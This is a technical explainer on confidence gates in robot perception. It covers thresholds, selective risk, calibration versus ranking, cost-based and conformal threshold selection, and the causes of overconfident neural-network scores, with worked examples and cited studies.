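# Confidence thresholds in robot vision and the risk of false confidence

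## How a confidence score decides whether a robot acts

Most robots that pick, sort or drive among objects find those objects with a learned vision model, a neural network trained on labelled images. The model takes a camera image and returns outputs such as "mug, inside this rectangle", each with a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1. Many robots act if the score reaches a set value, the threshold, and otherwise do something more cautious, such as stopping, looking again or asking a person. This kind of rule is a confidence gate, and the cautious alternative is its fallback.

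Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that makes a prediction and one that scores it. The classifier returns the prediction only if the score is at or above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. They trace this idea to work by Chow in 1957. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, study the same rule on robots, where abstaining means handing over to a fallback policy.

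A confidence gate takes almost no computation, since it only compares a score with a threshold. It works to the extent that right outputs score high and wrong ones score low. The dangerous failure is false confidence, in which an output that is wrong for the robot's task scores at or above the threshold.

### From image to command

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to pick up a mug. The camera image goes to a detector. A common choice is Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, which finds objects named in free text and needs no fixed list of classes. According to the developers' notes on Hugging Face, it produces 900 candidate boxes by default, each with a similarity score for every word in the prompt. The software keeps only the boxes whose best similarity is above a "box threshold". The robot's own decision rule therefore receives only scores that have already passed one threshold.

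The confidence score measures how well a patch of image matches a word such as "mug", but it may not equal the chance that the box is right. The cut-off for accepting a box is a setting that can be changed. Roboflow's documentation page *Grounding DINO* gives a default of 0.5 for one packaged version of the model, while He (2026), in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, counts a target as found above 0.35. A box that scores 0.4 for "mug" would therefore pass He's cut-off but not Roboflow's default.

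In Automation World's *Industrial Machine Vision*, Raffaella Zavattaro, chair of the Italian machine builder GEFIT, lists four stages between an image and a robot's movement: classify the object, locate it in the image, estimate its position and orientation in space, and generate a command. A detector's confidence score comes from the first two stages. The third adds errors from depth measurement and camera calibration, so a robot can identify a mug correctly and still miss it when it tries to grasp it. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) point out that even a high-confidence detection can be placed wrongly on the floor plan if the camera views the ground at a shallow angle.

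The system then compares the score with the threshold. Some systems also combine results from several images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a sign detector whose output becomes a confirmed detection only after enough hits over several images. This filters out an error that appears in a single frame but does little about one that persists from frame to frame.

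What a robot does when the score is too low depends on the machine. With a look-again gate, the robot acts on its current view if the score is high and otherwise takes another, which requires moving the camera and adds delay. For a robot picking parts out of a bin, Zavattaro recommends a second scan and then, if the score is still too low, a controlled halt of that one station. She also holds that no single threshold suits every application, because the right level depends on the consequences of a failure. Her article is a practitioner's account and offers no measurements. Her example of "a 94% probability" that a shape matches the part illustrates a very common reading of the score as the chance of being right. That reading is correct only if somebody has checked that outputs scored 0.94 are right about 94% of the time.

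### Ten detections and two thresholds

The ten detections below come from an invented example in which a robot has to fetch a particular mug. A person later marked whether each bounding box was on that mug.

| Detection | Score | Right for the task? | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | act | act |
| B | 0.91 | yes | act | act |
| C | 0.88 | no (a similar mug) | act | act |
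| D | 0.82 | yes | act | act |
| E | 0.74 | yes | act | act |
| F | 0.66 | yes | act | fall back |
| G | 0.58 | no (a bowl) | act | fall back |
| H | 0.52 | yes | act | fall back |
| I | 0.41 | yes | fall back | fall back |
| J | 0.30 | no (a shadow) | fall back | fall back |

Coverage is the share of cases in which the gate lets the robot act, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. At a threshold of 0.5, the robot acts in eight of ten cases and is wrong in two, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 25%. At 0.7, it acts in five and is wrong in one, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. Raising the threshold prevents the error with the bowl but also prevents two good grasps.

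Raising the threshold further doesn't necessarily help. At 0.85 only A, B and C remain, and selective risk rises to 33% because C is wrong but has one of the highest scores. C is false confidence at all of these thresholds. Detection I is nearly the opposite, a right answer with a low score, and it makes the robot stop needlessly. People often describe both as "the model's confidence was off", although only C sends the gripper to the wrong object.

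A model is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy across groups of outputs with similar scores. The ten detections in the table are far too few to measure ECE, but they show how an overall average can mislead. Their mean score is 0.68 and 70% are right, which looks excellent, but the four highest-scoring detections have a mean score of 0.89 and only 75% are right.

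Ranking quality is a separate property that describes how well the score places right outputs above wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which the right output has the higher score. Here, seven right and three wrong detections make 21 pairs, and the right detection scores higher in 14 of them, so AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

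A gate's decisions depend mainly on how the scores rank the detections. If every score in the table were halved, calibration would change drastically, but a threshold of 0.25 would let through the same eight detections that 0.5 did before. Rabanser and Papernot prove a bound on the gap between a selective classifier and a perfect ordering, and the bound includes a term for ranking errors. They find that the usual calibration methods, which rescale scores without reordering them, do little to shrink this gap. With a perfect ordering, the robot in the table could act on seven of the ten cases without making a mistake. Rescaling can't achieve that, because C would still outrank D. Gaus and colleagues similarly argue that ECE does not directly test whether a robot's act-or-defer decisions are good. Calibration still matters for reading a threshold of 0.8 as "at most 20% wrong at the cut-off".

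These quantities describe only the images on which they were measured. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which the robot works, such as dimmer light, a fuller table or a new camera. Gaus and colleagues distinguish two forms. The inputs may degrade while the objects stay familiar, or objects may appear that belong to none of the classes the model was trained to recognize. Both can change coverage and selective risk even if the threshold stays the same. If the scores of correct detections fall, coverage drops and the robot stalls, which its operators will notice. If wrong detections keep their high scores, selective risk rises while the robot continues to work at its normal pace.

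### A gate on a grasping robot

*Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives enough of its settings to follow a confidence gate cycle by cycle. The robot has two arms mounted 0.60 m apart. The worker arm carries the gripper. The observer arm carries a camera that records colour and depth, and moves to keep the gripper and the target object in view. Grounding DINO locates both from text prompts, and a tracker follows their bounding boxes between detector runs. Twenty times a second, the system computes the displacement from gripper to target and moves the worker arm to reduce it, a technique called visual servoing.

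The gate multiplies the commanded velocity by 1 or by 0. With *c*<sub>T</sub> for the target's confidence and *c*<sub>G</sub> for the gripper's, it is open when

√(*c*<sub>T</sub> × *c*<sub>G</sub>) ≥ 0.5.

The left-hand side is the geometric mean of the two scores. Suppose the gripper scores 0.9 and the target, half hidden, scores 0.25. The geometric mean is 0.47, below the threshold of 0.5, so the arm stops. An ordinary average would be 0.58, and the arm would continue towards an object that the detector has barely matched. Multiplying the scores prevents a clear view of the gripper from fully making up for a poor view of the target, and if either score is zero, the arm stops regardless of the other. Even so, a threshold of 0.5 lets the arm keep moving with a target score of only 0.27 if the gripper scores 0.95.

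A second rule governs recovery. If confidence stays below 0.6 for 15 consecutive cycles (0.75 seconds), the worker arm pauses and the observer arm tries other viewpoints around the last known position. It rates each viewpoint by a weighted sum in which mean detection confidence counts for 0.4, and box size, valid depth readings and stability over time count for 0.2 each. The worker resumes once both confidences have held at 0.8 or more for five cycles (0.25 seconds). If this doesn't happen within 10 seconds, both arms halt. The thresholds for pausing and resuming differ because a score fluctuating around a single threshold would repeatedly stop and start the arm. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the gate is open while the 15-cycle count runs, so at its top speed of 5 cm per second the arm can travel almost 4 cm before it pauses.

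Every step here depends on the confidence score, which stops the arm, starts the search, helps to choose the new view and restarts the arm. If a wrong object scored 0.85 from some angle, the search would end and the gripper would move towards that object.

Hu and colleagues tested each method on 50 random placements of each of nine small objects, including a battery, a bolt and a peanut, for a total of 450 trials per method. The full system succeeded in 94% of trials, compared with 76% for a reactive policy that moved the camera only after severe occlusion and 64% for a fixed camera. A trial counted as a success if the gripper closed within 2 cm of the target, even if the robot didn't lift the object. Over the last 2 cm, the system stops correcting sideways and the arm continues along its approach.

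These results support using an active camera, but they are weak evidence for the gate. The observer policies compared all used the same detector and servo law, including the gate, so the 30-point difference between 94% and 64% comes from how the camera moved. The researchers tested the gate more directly in an ablation, switching off one component at a time. Without the confidence handling, success fell to 86%, and the arm jittered during final alignment because it kept moving on unstable detections. Without the search for a new view, success fell to 72%. On these figures, searching for a new view after a pause contributed more to success than the pause itself.

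Even that comparison is hard to interpret. The paper counts 18 trials in which the full system triggered recovery. If that means 18 of the 450, removing the search should have lowered the success rate by at most four percentage points, but it fell by 22. Perhaps the count covers only some of the trials, or the ablation used harder placements. The reported metrics are success, closing error, recovery time and cycle time, so they don't show how often a wrong detection passed the gate.

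### Acting on presence and acting on absence

The grasping arm moves when the detector reports an object, so it waits if a real object scores below the threshold. A robot that drives among obstacles often moves because the detector has reported nothing in the way. If a real obstacle scores below the threshold, the detector leaves it off the list and the robot keeps going.

TIER IV's *CenterPoint TensorRT*, the documentation for a detector used in self-driving software, describes a common kind of threshold. Detected objects that score below a set value, 0.4 by default, "are ignored". This detector uses laser-scanner data, but camera detectors apply the same kind of threshold. Raising it makes a grasping robot more cautious, but it makes a driving robot less cautious because the robot ignores more possible obstacles. A high score for something that isn't there makes a grasping robot reach for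 the wrong thing, but only makes a driving robot brake unnecessarily.

When a robot acts because it detects nothing, the confidence gate also has no score to check. A missed detection occurs when an object is present but yields no detection above the threshold. The planner then receives an empty space with no low score attached, so no cautious fallback starts. In effect, the fallback is to keep driving. Gaus and colleagues tried something similar in a simple simulation. Collisions rose substantially when they replaced a safe wait with straight-ahead motion as the fallback.

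Remembering objects across several images delays the effect of missed detections. In a scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car, and its tracker keeps the obstacle in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. Fourteen consecutive misses would be very unlikely if the misses were independent, but an object that is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a physical test at 25 mph in which a person partly blocked a stop sign. The confidence threshold was 0.75 and the stopping distance was 19 m. Detection failed, and the paper classes the outcome as an unsafe condition.

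Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, measured how many dangerous situations a system misses because it fails to locate a person at all. They placed simulated stationary robots in public video of pedestrians and checked at each moment whether a robot should stop because somebody was within half a metre of it. If the system had no position estimate for a person, the rule returned "proceed". With a lenient confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector found 43% of the annotated pedestrians in one scene and 26% in the other. Using a plain distance rule and the most accurate of three methods for estimating where people stood, the system missed 56.7% of the dangerous samples in the first scene. Missing estimates accounted for 33.0 percentage points of this and wrong positions for the other 23.7. In the second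 scene it missed 77.5%, with 64.2 points due to missing estimates.

Those rates are specific to the set-up. The cameras looked down from above, the researchers had not retrained the detector for such views, and no robot moved. The results also don't separate people whose detections the threshold removed from people for whom the network produced no usable box. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the camera angle. Undetected people cannot trigger false alarms, so missing them slightly lowered the rate of unnecessary stops, and an operator who watched only that rate would have thought the system was doing well.

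Dwedar and colleagues instead use the score to help set a safety margin around each reported obstacle, in a system that steers two small robots through a laboratory. The score is kept as a field in the scene description. The margin is the sum of the robot's radius, its position error, a perception term, the distance it can travel during processing delays, and a fixed reserve. The perception term increases as confidence falls, so an uncertain obstacle takes up more room on the map, whereas a cut-off might have deleted it. The robots must also stay inside a corridor of floor that the vision model has labelled as traversable, so part of the decision again depends on whether a label is present. An obstacle that the model fails to report gets no margin, and if the model labels the floor there as free, the corridor check passes as well.

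## The theory of choosing a threshold

The grasping robot described above stops when its combined score drops below 0.5, but its designers could have chosen 0.4 or 0.8. The best value depends on how much worse a wrong action is than a pause, and on how closely the score matches the chance of being right. Designers who know both can find the threshold with a short calculation. Those who don't trust the score can instead set the threshold from labelled examples, which gives a guarantee about the average error, provided the robot later meets the same kind of cases.

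### The price of an error and the price of a pause

Let *p* be the probability that a detection is right for the task. A robot that acts makes an error with probability 1 − *p*, so acting costs (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>err</sub> on average, where *C*<sub>err</sub> is the cost of an error. Deferring to the fallback costs *C*<sub>def</sub> whether the detection was right or wrong. The robot should act when

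(1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>err</sub> ≤ *C*<sub>def</sub>, which is the same as *p* ≥ 1 − *C*<sub>def</sub>/*C*<sub>err</sub>.

Suppose that grasping the wrong object incurs a loss of 20 units and asking a person incurs a loss of 1. The robot then needs a *p* of at least 0.95 to grasp without asking. If the objects are soft and cheap, so that a wrong grasp incurs a loss of only 4, a *p* of 0.75 is enough.

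Chow (1957) set up the problem for a machine that recognizes characters from a noisy signal, giving separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The rule is usually named after him, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits it to his 1970 paper. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a more general form in which the penalty for rejecting can differ from case to case. A robot that hands rejected cases to an operator might have one beside it during the day and nobody within reach at night. If the penalty for rejecting is 4 at night instead of 1, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.80.

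The same arithmetic gives the expected loss from false confidence. Suppose a detection scores 0.96, but detections like it are right only 80% of the time. The robot acts because the score is above 0.95, with an expected loss of 0.20 × 20 = 4, compared with 1 for deferring. If a detection instead scores 0.90 but detections like it are right 99% of the time, the robot defers and loses 1, when acting would have had an expected loss of 0.2. With these values, deferring when the robot should act adds at most 1 unit to the expected loss, while acting when it should defer can add up to 19.

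Designers can also skip the probabilities and compare thresholds directly on labelled cases. Gaus and colleagues give the average cost per case at a given threshold as

*C*<sub>err</sub> × selective risk × coverage + *C*<sub>def</sub> × (1 − coverage).

For the ten detections in the earlier table, with a deferral cost of 1, the formula gives these averages.

| Threshold | Acts | Wrong | Average cost if an error costs 20 | Average cost if an error costs 2 |
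|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 0.5 |

When errors carry a high penalty, the best of these thresholds is 0.90, just above the similar mug's score of 0.88. Even then, the robot does only slightly better than one that always asks for help, which would incur a penalty of 1.0. When errors carry a low penalty, the best threshold is 0.40. Gaus and colleagues found the same tendency in recorded activity data, where the best setting moved from accepting every prediction to deferring often as the cost ratio rose to 20. They point out that the formula assigns a fixed penalty to deferring and leaves out failures of the fallback itself. Deferring can be dangerous, for example, if the robot stops in the path of a forklift.

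Sometimes nobody can quantify the loss from a pause. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes two methods that don't require this figure. A designer can set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. A warehouse that needs its robot to handle 90% of items unaided has in effect chosen the second method.

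### The opposite threshold for an obstacle

A driving robot has to decide whether to keep a possible obstacle or ignore it. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive the rule for that decision. Let λ be the number of false alarms that the designers would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box is real with probability *p*, keeping it causes 1 − *p* false alarms on average. Dropping it causes *p* misses, each as bad as λ false alarms. Keeping the box is the better choice when

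1 − *p* ≤ λ*p*, which is the same as *p* ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

If missing a real object is 19 times as bad as a false detection (λ = 19), the confidence threshold should be 0.05. For a faint shape with a 30% chance of being a real object, the expected loss is 0.7 if a vehicle keeps the detection and 5.7 if it drops it, so the vehicle should brake. A robot arm that needs a probability of 0.95 should leave the same shape alone.

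These thresholds are at opposite ends of the scale, yet both robots require the same certainty. The arm needs a 95% chance that the mug is there, and the vehicle needs a 95% chance that the path is clear, which leaves at most a 5% chance of an obstacle. A shared detector can cause problems on a mobile robot with both an arm and wheels. If the software deletes every box scoring below 0.35 before passing the list on, the arm is unaffected, but the robot won't brake for boxes between 0.05 and 0.35 when it should.

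Even a very low threshold can't recover an object that never got a box. Taylor and colleagues kept every box that scored at least 0.001, and 11–18% of the objects still had no matching box. The rule also depends on *p* being accurate near the threshold. At λ = 10 the threshold is 9.1%, but in one set of foggy road images about 17% of the boxes near that value were real. A vehicle that applied the rule to those estimates would discard some boxes it should brake for.

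### When a gate needs calibration and when it needs ranking

Suppose detections scored 0.96 are right only 80% of the time. An engineer can replace 0.96 with 0.80 and correct the other scores in the same way. If accuracy rises steadily with the score, a strictly increasing function can map every score to its observed accuracy, which calibrates the scores without changing their ranking.

Correcting the scores with an increasing function has the same effect on the gate as moving the threshold. After the correction, a threshold of 0.95 excludes detections that used to score 0.96, but the engineer could have excluded them by raising the threshold on the old scores. An increasing function also can't calibrate both groups if detections scored 0.88 are right less often than those scored 0.82, because it keeps their order.

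A model can have good calibration or good ranking without the other. If it gave all ten detections in the table a score of 0.70, it would be perfectly calibrated on them, since seven of the ten are right, but its gate could only accept all of them or none. The halved scores from the earlier example keep their original ranking, but none would ever reach a threshold of 0.95.

A gate whose threshold is chosen by testing values on labelled cases only needs confidence scores that rank cases well. Gaus and colleagues similarly compare uncertainty scores by setting each score's threshold so that every method acts on the same share of cases. A gate whose threshold is calculated from costs also needs calibrated scores, though mainly near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that if deferring costs a fifth as much as an error, the robot only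 has to know whether *p* exceeds 0.8, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.96 doesn't affect its decision. When costs vary from case to case, the threshold moves, and calibration matters over the whole range it moves through. In every case, the ranking determines how many good actions the robot has to give up to avoid a bad one.

Taylor and colleagues offer both kinds of rule. The simpler one counts misses and false alarms at every possible threshold on 21,831 labelled driving images and picks the threshold with the lowest weighted total for a given λ. It doesn't require interpreting the scores as probabilities. The other trains a second model to estimate the probability that each box is real, from its score, size, position, neighbours and other detector outputs, and then applies a threshold of 1/(1 + λ). Because this estimate uses more than the score, it can also rank the boxes differently,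 which remapping the score could not do.

A correction that differs by class can also change the order of detections. Suppose a detector is overconfident about glasses but accurate about mugs. Lowering only the glasses' scores can move a glass scored at 0.9 below a mug scored at 0.8. Setting a separate threshold for each class has the same effect. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes separate thresholds for this reason, and shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow's analysis assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people usually lack in real problems.

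### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps an expected error within a chosen limit. It doesn't require the score to be a probability, or even to rank detections well. A poor score makes the threshold less useful, but the expected error still stays within the limit.

A driving robot, for example, must not miss too many obstacles. To choose its threshold, engineers first define a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the detector did on one image. In this case, the loss is the share of real objects that have no matching detection at or above the threshold, so missing one of four objects gives a loss of 0.25. The engineers then set a limit α on the average loss, say 0.10, run the detector on *n* labelled images that were not used in training, and calculate the average loss *R* at each candidate threshold.

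The obvious choice would be the highest threshold at which *R* is at most 0.10. But a threshold that just meets the budget on those images could exceed it on the next one. Conformal risk control therefore adds one imaginary image with the worst possible loss, 1, and requires

(*n* × *R* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose the engineers have 99 images and get the following invented results.

| Threshold | Total loss over 99 images | Plain average | Average with the correction | Within 0.10? |
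|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 0.160 | 0.168 | no |
| 0.4 | 12.0 | 0.121 | 0.130 | no |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 0.096 | 0.105 | no |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 0.071 | 0.080 | yes |

With the plain average, a threshold of 0.3 would have been acceptable, but with the correction the highest acceptable threshold is 0.2. The correction shrinks as the number of images grows, and with 999 images it would add at most 0.001 to the average. With fewer than nine images, no threshold could meet a budget of 0.10, because the imaginary image alone would add more than that.

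*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) separates the proof into a few steps. If the engineers could see the robot's next image and its labels, they would add it to the set and pick the highest threshold at which the average loss over all 100 images is at most 0.10. If the next image was equally likely to be any of the 100, its expected loss at that threshold is also at most 0.10. Since the engineers can't see it, they assume its loss is as large as possible, which gives them the same threshold or a lower one. Lowering the threshold never increases the number of missed objects, so the bound still holds.

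The phrase "could have been any of the 100" describes exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and test cases could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. This holds when all the cases are drawn independently from the same source, but not when, for example, the calibration images were recorded on summer mornings and the robot works on winter evenings. Taylor and colleagues note that weather persists, so the images a vehicle records in a fog bank are not a random sample from a collection with mixed weather. They therefore set a separate threshold for each weather condition.

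*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that are not exchangeable. According to Taylor and colleagues, it gives less weight to calibration examples that seem unlike the current case. Its bound includes a penalty for the distance between the calibration and current distributions, a distance that is unknown in practice. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to improve valid procedures of this kind, but it still requires exchangeable data and a fixed model. An engineer who retrains the detector therefore has to calibrate again.

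*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the guarantee is an average over the choice of calibration data as well as the test case. An unlucky set of 99 images can yield a threshold that misses more than 10%. Even with a typical set, a robot could find every object in nine images out of ten and miss everything in the tenth, perhaps because it is dark. The bound would still hold, but it would not be useful for decisions in the dark.

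A limit on misses does not limit false alarms either. When Taylor and colleagues held the average miss fraction to 20%, the number of false alarms per image ranged from 1.6 to 117, depending on the data set and conditions. The limit on misses also has to be achievable at the most cautious setting. If the detector gives no box to 15% of objects, no threshold can keep misses to 10%.

A grasping robot's designers usually care more about selective risk. The ordinary guarantee doesn't cover it, because selective risk can rise with the threshold, as it did in the ten-detection example. Angelopoulos replaces the requirement that risk never rise with the threshold with one about stability, which measures how much adding or removing one calibration case changes the risk. The guarantee gets looser as the choice of threshold becomes less stable. Good ranking helps here too, because removing one case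 then tends to shift the threshold past only a few others.

Angelopoulos tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted predictions. Accuracy was slightly below the target without a correction for instability and slightly above it with one. He estimated the correction, 0.006, by resampling the calibration data, and left it to future work to prove that such estimates are reliable. The calibration and test images came from the same collection, so the experiment supports the mathematics but does not test what happens when a robot moves to a new place.

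### When a new threshold changes what the robot sees

A robot's own behaviour can break exchangeability, even if the robot never leaves the building. Suppose engineers record images while a robot drives around, label them, and use them to calculate a new threshold, which they install. The robot now treats more shapes as obstacles and steers wider around chairs, so it sees them from positions that are rare in the recordings. The detector may do worse from those positions. Recording new images under the new threshold may not fix the problem, because the next threshold would change the route again.

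Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. They treat a whole room as one case instead of averaging over the positions a robot happens to visit. The room's misdetection cost is 1 if the detector's boxes fail to cover the obstacles in view from even one position, and 0 otherwise. This worst-case cost doesn't depend on where the robot goes, so a change in its behaviour can't invalidate the calibration.

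Dixit and colleagues adjust a safety margin added to every side of every box. They built 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs, and ran 3DETR, an existing detector that finds objects in three-dimensional data. For each room they found the smallest margin at which the enlarged boxes covered the visible chairs from each of 2,000 fixed positions. To allow misdetections in at most 15% of new rooms, the basic conformal method would use the 341st smallest of these 400 margins. Dixit and colleagues use a somewhat stricter cutoff, so that the 15% limit holds with 99% probability for the one calibration set they have. They add that the same procedure could set a confidence threshold for models that score each point in space as occupied or free.

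The resulting margin was 0.75 m, which widens a 0.6 m box to 2.1 m. Keeping every enlarged box on the map would make a furnished room almost impassable, so the software keeps only the region shared by all the boxes for an obstacle, seen from different positions. If every enlarged box covers the obstacle, so does their overlap, and the blocked area shrinks quickly as the robot moves. Using the overlap is sound only because the calibration covers all positions in the room at once. A planner then keeps the robot inside the space the map shows as free and rules out any motion that would make a collision unavoidable.

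Dixit and colleagues compared this with a version that averages misdetections over positions as well as rooms. For the same nominal limit of 15%, the averaged version produced a margin of only 0.05 m. In 100 new simulated rooms, it marked part of a chair as free space in 54% of runs, and the robot collided in 14%. The worst-case version had no misdetections and no collisions. Part of this gap would exist even if the robot's route had not changed, because a run passes through many positions, and a detector that fails at a small share of them can still fail at least once in most runs.

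A second test better isolates the effect of changing the route. The researchers made the planner put ten times as much weight on the distance to the goal, which took the robot to positions less like those in the calibration set. Misdetections rose from 54% to 64% of runs for the averaged version and from 0% to 2% for the worst-case version. With about 100 rooms per setting, a ten-point difference could be chance. Even with more misdetections, collisions for the averaged version fell from 14% to 2%. The route also determines whether the robot drives into space that the map wrongly shows as free.

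The worst-case version achieved its safety by being cautious. It reached the goal in slightly fewer rooms than the alternatives, and it had no misdetections even though the limit allowed 15%, which suggests its margin was larger than these rooms required. Retraining the detector on similar rooms reduced the margin, but rooms used for retraining can't also be used for calibration. With 200 rooms for each purpose, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached the goal in 94% of runs. With 300 for retraining and only 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 m and success fell to 76%.

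The physical trials used a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, in 30 arrangements of real chairs. With a margin of 0.73 m, it stayed safe in 90% of trials, above the 85% target, and its paths were about as long as those of the averaged version. The averaged version, with a margin of 0.02 m, misdetected free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. In the narrowest layouts, the gaps were about 1.8 m wide, and the larger margin left only 0.4 m of usable space.

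That is strong evidence that the larger margin prevented collisions. It is weaker evidence for the 85% guarantee, since three failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate from about 2% to 27%. The physical rooms also held four to eight chairs, compared with one to five in the calibration rooms, and the researchers deliberately arranged some of them to hide the goal or crowd the path. The theorem assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, so the good result in the physical rooms reflects a margin larger than those rooms required. The theorem also assumes that obstacles stay still, which excludes a person walking through.

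## Why learned perception can be confident and wrong

In the ten-detection example, a mug that only resembled the right one scored 0.88, higher than five correct detections. Several mechanisms can produce a score like that. Mathematicians have proved that some occur in simplified networks, experiments support others, and a few follow directly from how engineers build a detector.

### A fixed list of labels

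The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per label, called a logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and sum to 1. If a network with three labels gives a photograph logits of 5 for "mug", 2 for "bowl" and 1 for "bottle", the softmax outputs are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The confidence score is the largest output, 0.94.

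*No Free Efficiency* (2026) writes the same score in terms of margins, where Δ<sub>j</sub> is the gap between the winning logit and the logit of another label *j*:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>−Δ<sub>j</sub></sup>).

The scores depend only on the gaps between the logits, so logits of −5, −8 and −9 also give 0.94, even though every label fits much worse. If the camera sees a stapler, the scores for mug, bowl and bottle still have to sum to 1, so "mug" can get a high score if the stapler looks somewhat more like a mug than like a bowl or a bottle.

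Engineers can add a label for "other", but the network has to learn it from examples, and a new object may not resemble any of them. They can also use the sigmoid function, which scores each label separately. The scores then don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they can all be low, but a stapler can still get a high score for "mug".

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its mean confidence was 0.80 on the house numbers, compared with 0.95 on familiar images. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers, all of which the network misclassified because it had no label for a digit. These results come from one small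 network, but they show that a confidence threshold can fail badly on images that no person would confuse.

### The reward for a wider margin

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which equals −ln *p* when the network gives the labelled answer a score of *p*. The labels are usually "hard", meaning that they assign a probability of 1 to one answer. Here are the numbers for two classes.

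| Margin in favour of the right answer | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The network already classifies the image correctly at a margin of 2. Widening the margin to 6 leaves the answer unchanged but cuts the loss by a factor of about 50, so training keeps pushing the margin wider.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a straight boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, a linear classifier's weights grow for as long as training continues. Once the weights separate the examples, doubling them doubles every margin and reduces the loss, so no finite set of weights is best. The growth is slow, following the logarithm of the number of training steps. For the examples closest to the boundary, going from a margin of 2 to a margin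 of 6 takes roughly 55 times as many steps. The proof extends to one layer of a deep network only in a restricted setting, so it shows that training pushes toward higher confidence but does not predict a particular detector's scores.

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain overconfidence in deep networks. If the earlier layers separate the training classes cleanly, the last layer tends to get very large weights, which inflate its probabilities. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) proposes a different training objective that keeps the weights from growing without limit. The network refines its prediction over several steps, and the objective also scores the early predictions, made when the image is still ambiguous. Very large logits would bring an extremely large penalty for a wrong early prediction, so the best weights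 are finite.

A score of 0.998 is reasonable on training images if the network gets them all right. But the network applies the same large weights to new images, and if it gets only 90 in 100 of those with a margin of 6 right, the score overstates its accuracy by almost ten percentage points. *No Free Efficiency* points out that wider margins make calibration worse only when confidence rises faster than accuracy.

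*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer network whose error on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training, while its cross-entropy loss on those images got worse. The network chose the right label more often, but its probabilities became less accurate. Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence to larger networks and to weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights, although they say they can't claim causality.

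Model size only partly explains overconfidence. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is overconfident even when its form matches the data exactly and it has far more examples than weights. They also constructed a classifier that is underconfident at some scores. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer vision networks are underconfident on familiar images. Hard labels therefore push towards overconfidence, but other parts of the training can outweigh their effect.

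### Far from the training data

Ideally, a network that has no label for a stapler would give every label a low score when shown one. Hein and colleagues proved that a very common family of networks instead gives at least one label a high score for some inputs far from the training data. These networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

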